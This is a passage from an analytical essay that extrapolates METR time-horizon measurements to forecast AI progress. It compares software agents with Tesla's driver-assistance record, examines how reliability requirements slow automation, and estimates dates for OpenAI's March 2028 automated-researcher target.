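| 99.9% | About 1/2,900 | 20 seconds | 50 seconds |

Measurements partly support the first row. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, gave METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The ratio is 5.5, close to the predicted 5.

The last two rows extend the curve far beyond what anyone has measured. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result. If one task in a hundred were impossible, a perfect agent would score only 99%.

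The curve's shape is also uncertain for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the formula predicts that cutting a task from 30 minutes to 5 raises success from 95 to 99 per cent, but on Fithian's evidence success might barely rise.

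If an agent were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, its 99% horizon would be about 1/69 of its 50% horizon, or 14 minutes instead of 5. But that assumption puts GPT-5's 80% horizon at about a third of its 50% horizon, which fits the measurements worse than the formula does.

A model with a 50% success rate can succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. In METR's example, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and varied from run to run on the rest. A company that can tell in advance which tasks belong to the first group can automate them reliably long before the general 99% horizon reaches that length. Robotaxi companies did much the same when they chose where their cars would drive.

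### The same measure applied to driving

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared software with other fields, including driving with Tesla's driver-assistance system. It treated an hour of driving without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task. The data came from a website that collects Tesla owners' reports and records from tracking apps. METR converted miles to time by assuming speeds of 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways.

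By this measure, the performance of Tesla's system doubled about every 20 months. Horizons in software, maths contests and science questions doubled every two to six months. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software but grew about as fast.

A lower starting point and a slower rate of improvement have very different effects on a forecast. A system that starts 50 times lower but improves equally fast needs 5.6 extra doublings to reach the same level. If each doubling takes four months, it gets there just under two years later. If it also improves more slowly, it falls further behind every year.

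A car that needs help every 100 miles must improve a thousandfold, or about ten doublings, to need it only every 100,000 miles. That would take 17 years at the rate METR measured for Tesla, or just over three years with a four-month doubling time. Karpathy recalls that Tesla gained two or three nines in five years. At that faster pace, the thousandfold gain would take five to seven and a half years.

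Neither estimate is reliable enough to use alone. Owners may use the system mainly where they expect it to work, and METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead but could not find usable data from it. METR's series also ends before Tesla took the monitors out of some robotaxis in January 2026, so anyone relying on 0.6 should first update it from the same website. Waymo has not published its requests per mile, but California's new reports on immobilised vehicles could eventually show a trend across several companies.

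AI also does worse on ordinary software work than on tests, and METR did not know whether it started from a lower level on ordinary work or was improving more slowly. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that both are true. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's tasks, Naam found that 80% horizons based on benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied.

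His evidence for a lower starting point is stronger than his evidence for a slower rate. The benchmark figures in his comparison are extrapolated from a general index of AI ability rather than measured by METR, and four months is a short period. Employees may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold down the internal success rate.

### Driving as a guide to AI timelines

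Gary Marcus and others expect slower progress from AI in general because of the driving record. They argue that demonstrations show the usual cases, while handling the rare ones takes most of the time, and that systems trained on examples will struggle with rare cases in any field. Karpathy drew a similar lesson from his years at Tesla. In his 2025 interview with Patel, he said he expected agents that could work like an employee to take about a decade.

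But AI has also exceeded many cautious expectations. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, yet a forecaster could easily have concluded that the most famous mathematical problems were many years away from the rate at which Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia solved open problems autonomously, which was only four out of 700.

Forecasters who followed AI closely were sometimes too cautious as well. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for METR's longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. Less than two months later, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative.

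She may have been too hard on herself. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, ranging from 5.3 to 66 hours. The work week reported for GPT-6 Astra in November is about 40 hours, at the upper edge of her range, though METR had changed its tasks by then. Her median was too low, but a reader who planned for her whole range would have been reasonably well prepared.

Other forecasts about software were only slightly too optimistic. One commenter on tdo's thread noted that *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress, predicted a score of 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025. The best score at that time was about 75 per cent. Models had passed 85 per cent by June 2026, so the forecast was less than a year late, whereas many driving forecasts were late by five years or more.

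The two records differ largely because they cover different kinds of task. Marcus's argument is strongest for work where even rare failures are unacceptable, such as running a taxi service, which needs almost every trip to go well. The mathematical results provide little evidence about such work, because a mathematician can discard any number of failed proofs.

### Features that predict fast or slow progress

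| Feature of the task | Faster progress is likely if | Slower progress is likely if |
|---|---|---|
| Required reliability | One success in many attempts is enough | Nearly every attempt has to succeed |
| Checking | A program can recognise success | An expert has to judge, or the result takes months to appear |
| Cost of failure in practice runs | An agent can fail thousands of times safely | Each failure may hurt someone or damage equipment |
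| Choice of domain | The user can leave out the hard cases | The hard cases arrive unannounced |

Automatic checking probably explains much of the recent progress in maths and programming. Developers improve models in these fields through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and automatic checks supply the rewards easily. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's new tests where judgement matters more. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But models have made some progress on such tasks. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came out "borderline above the bar" on the design test, while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

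Knowing that a task can be checked automatically is not enough to predict when computers will master it, though. A program can tell who won at Go as easily as at chess, yet computers surpassed the best people at chess in 1997 and at Go only in 2016. METR attributes the gap to Go's far larger number of possible positions.

Driving differs from mathematics most clearly in how reliable it must be. A crash is an obvious sign of failure, but driving is hard because failures must be so rare. By the formula, raising success from 50 to 99.9 per cent on tasks of the same length requires 11.5 doublings. That would take about three and a half years at METR's latest rate and 19 years at Tesla's measured rate.

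These features often conflict in real jobs. A programmer can test most changes automatically, but an agent that maintains a bank's payment system has to avoid even rare errors. For a job like this, a forecaster should give separate dates for writing the code and for running the system unattended.

### OpenAI's target for March 2028

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) contains a forecast that suits this procedure. The company reports "strong progress" toward its goal of having an automated AI researcher that can work under human supervision by March 2028. It believes it has already met an earlier goal of building a "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks, including some involving a few days' work.

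The target doesn't specify how long the tasks are, how often the system must succeed, or how much supervision it may have. A researcher should be able to do more than an intern, so a reasonable test is a month-long project (160 working hours) with an 80 per cent chance of success. Four versions of this test differ in the kind of task and the help allowed.

METR's 40-hour horizon fits the version with clearly specified tasks and automatic checks. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives a 46 per cent success rate on research tasks delegated within OpenAI that would take a person two to four hours. With β at 0.6 and a typical task length of 2.8 hours, this implies a 50 per cent horizon of about 2.4 hours.

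Some of those successes probably depended on people. In its September figures, OpenAI counts a task as a success even if someone stepped in, and over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks had at least one intervention. If half of the successes on the shorter tasks would have failed without help, the unaided success rate would be 23 per cent and the horizon about 42 minutes. This correction is deliberately harsh, because an agent may not have needed every intervention, and shorter tasks probably receive fewer.

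The number of doublings still needed has one part for length and one for reliability:

doublings needed = log2(required length ÷ current 50% horizon) + logit(p) ÷ β

For a month-long task by METR's measure, this is log2(160 ÷ 40) + 1.39 ÷ 0.6, or 2 + 2.3 = 4.3 doublings. The table counts from November 2026. Its fast rate is METR's latest, and its slow rate is the seven-month doubling that METR first reported for 2019 onward.

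| Month-long work at 80% reliability | Current 50% horizon | Doublings needed | One every 3.6 months | One every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly specified tasks with automatic checks | 40 hours | 4.3 | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 |
| OpenAI's own research tasks, where people may step in | 2.4 hours | 8.4 | Mid-2029 | Late 2031 |
| The same tasks, with nobody stepping in | 42 minutes | 10.1 | Late 2029 | Late 2032 |
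| Research in which the agent also chooses the questions | Not measured | Unknown | No date | No date |

Correcting a forecast for live human help adds less than two doublings, or 6 to 12 months. The difference between METR's prepared tasks and OpenAI's everyday ones adds about four doublings, or 15 to 28 months, so a forecaster who corrected only for the help would miss most of the delay.

The dates for OpenAI's own tasks could be too early. Faisal gives Naam's adjusted estimate of OpenAI's internal 80% horizon as 16 minutes, but the formula gives about 28. Starting from 16 minutes would delay the dates by less than one doubling time. A slower growth rate would matter more. If the horizon on everyday research tasks grows half as fast as on METR's tasks, the dates in the slow column are roughly right even if METR's own trend doesn't slow.

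These dates could also be too late. Newsroom America mentions a METR study that found AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. If doublings came twice as often as they do now, OpenAI's agents would reach the second version in early 2028, in time for the target.

The last row has no date because there are too few measurements of this kind of judgement to fit a trend. OpenAI writes that people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and that high-level planning is a minimal share of what its agents produce.

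OpenAI will therefore probably be able to say in March 2028 that it has met its target, since "under human supervision" allows people to choose the questions and correct the agent. Unless progress speeds up considerably, OpenAI is unlikely to have a system by then that can work alone for a month on one of its ordinary research problems. OpenAI already records interventions by task length, so it could make the forecast much easier to score by stating now what task length, success rate and number of interventions would count as meeting the target.
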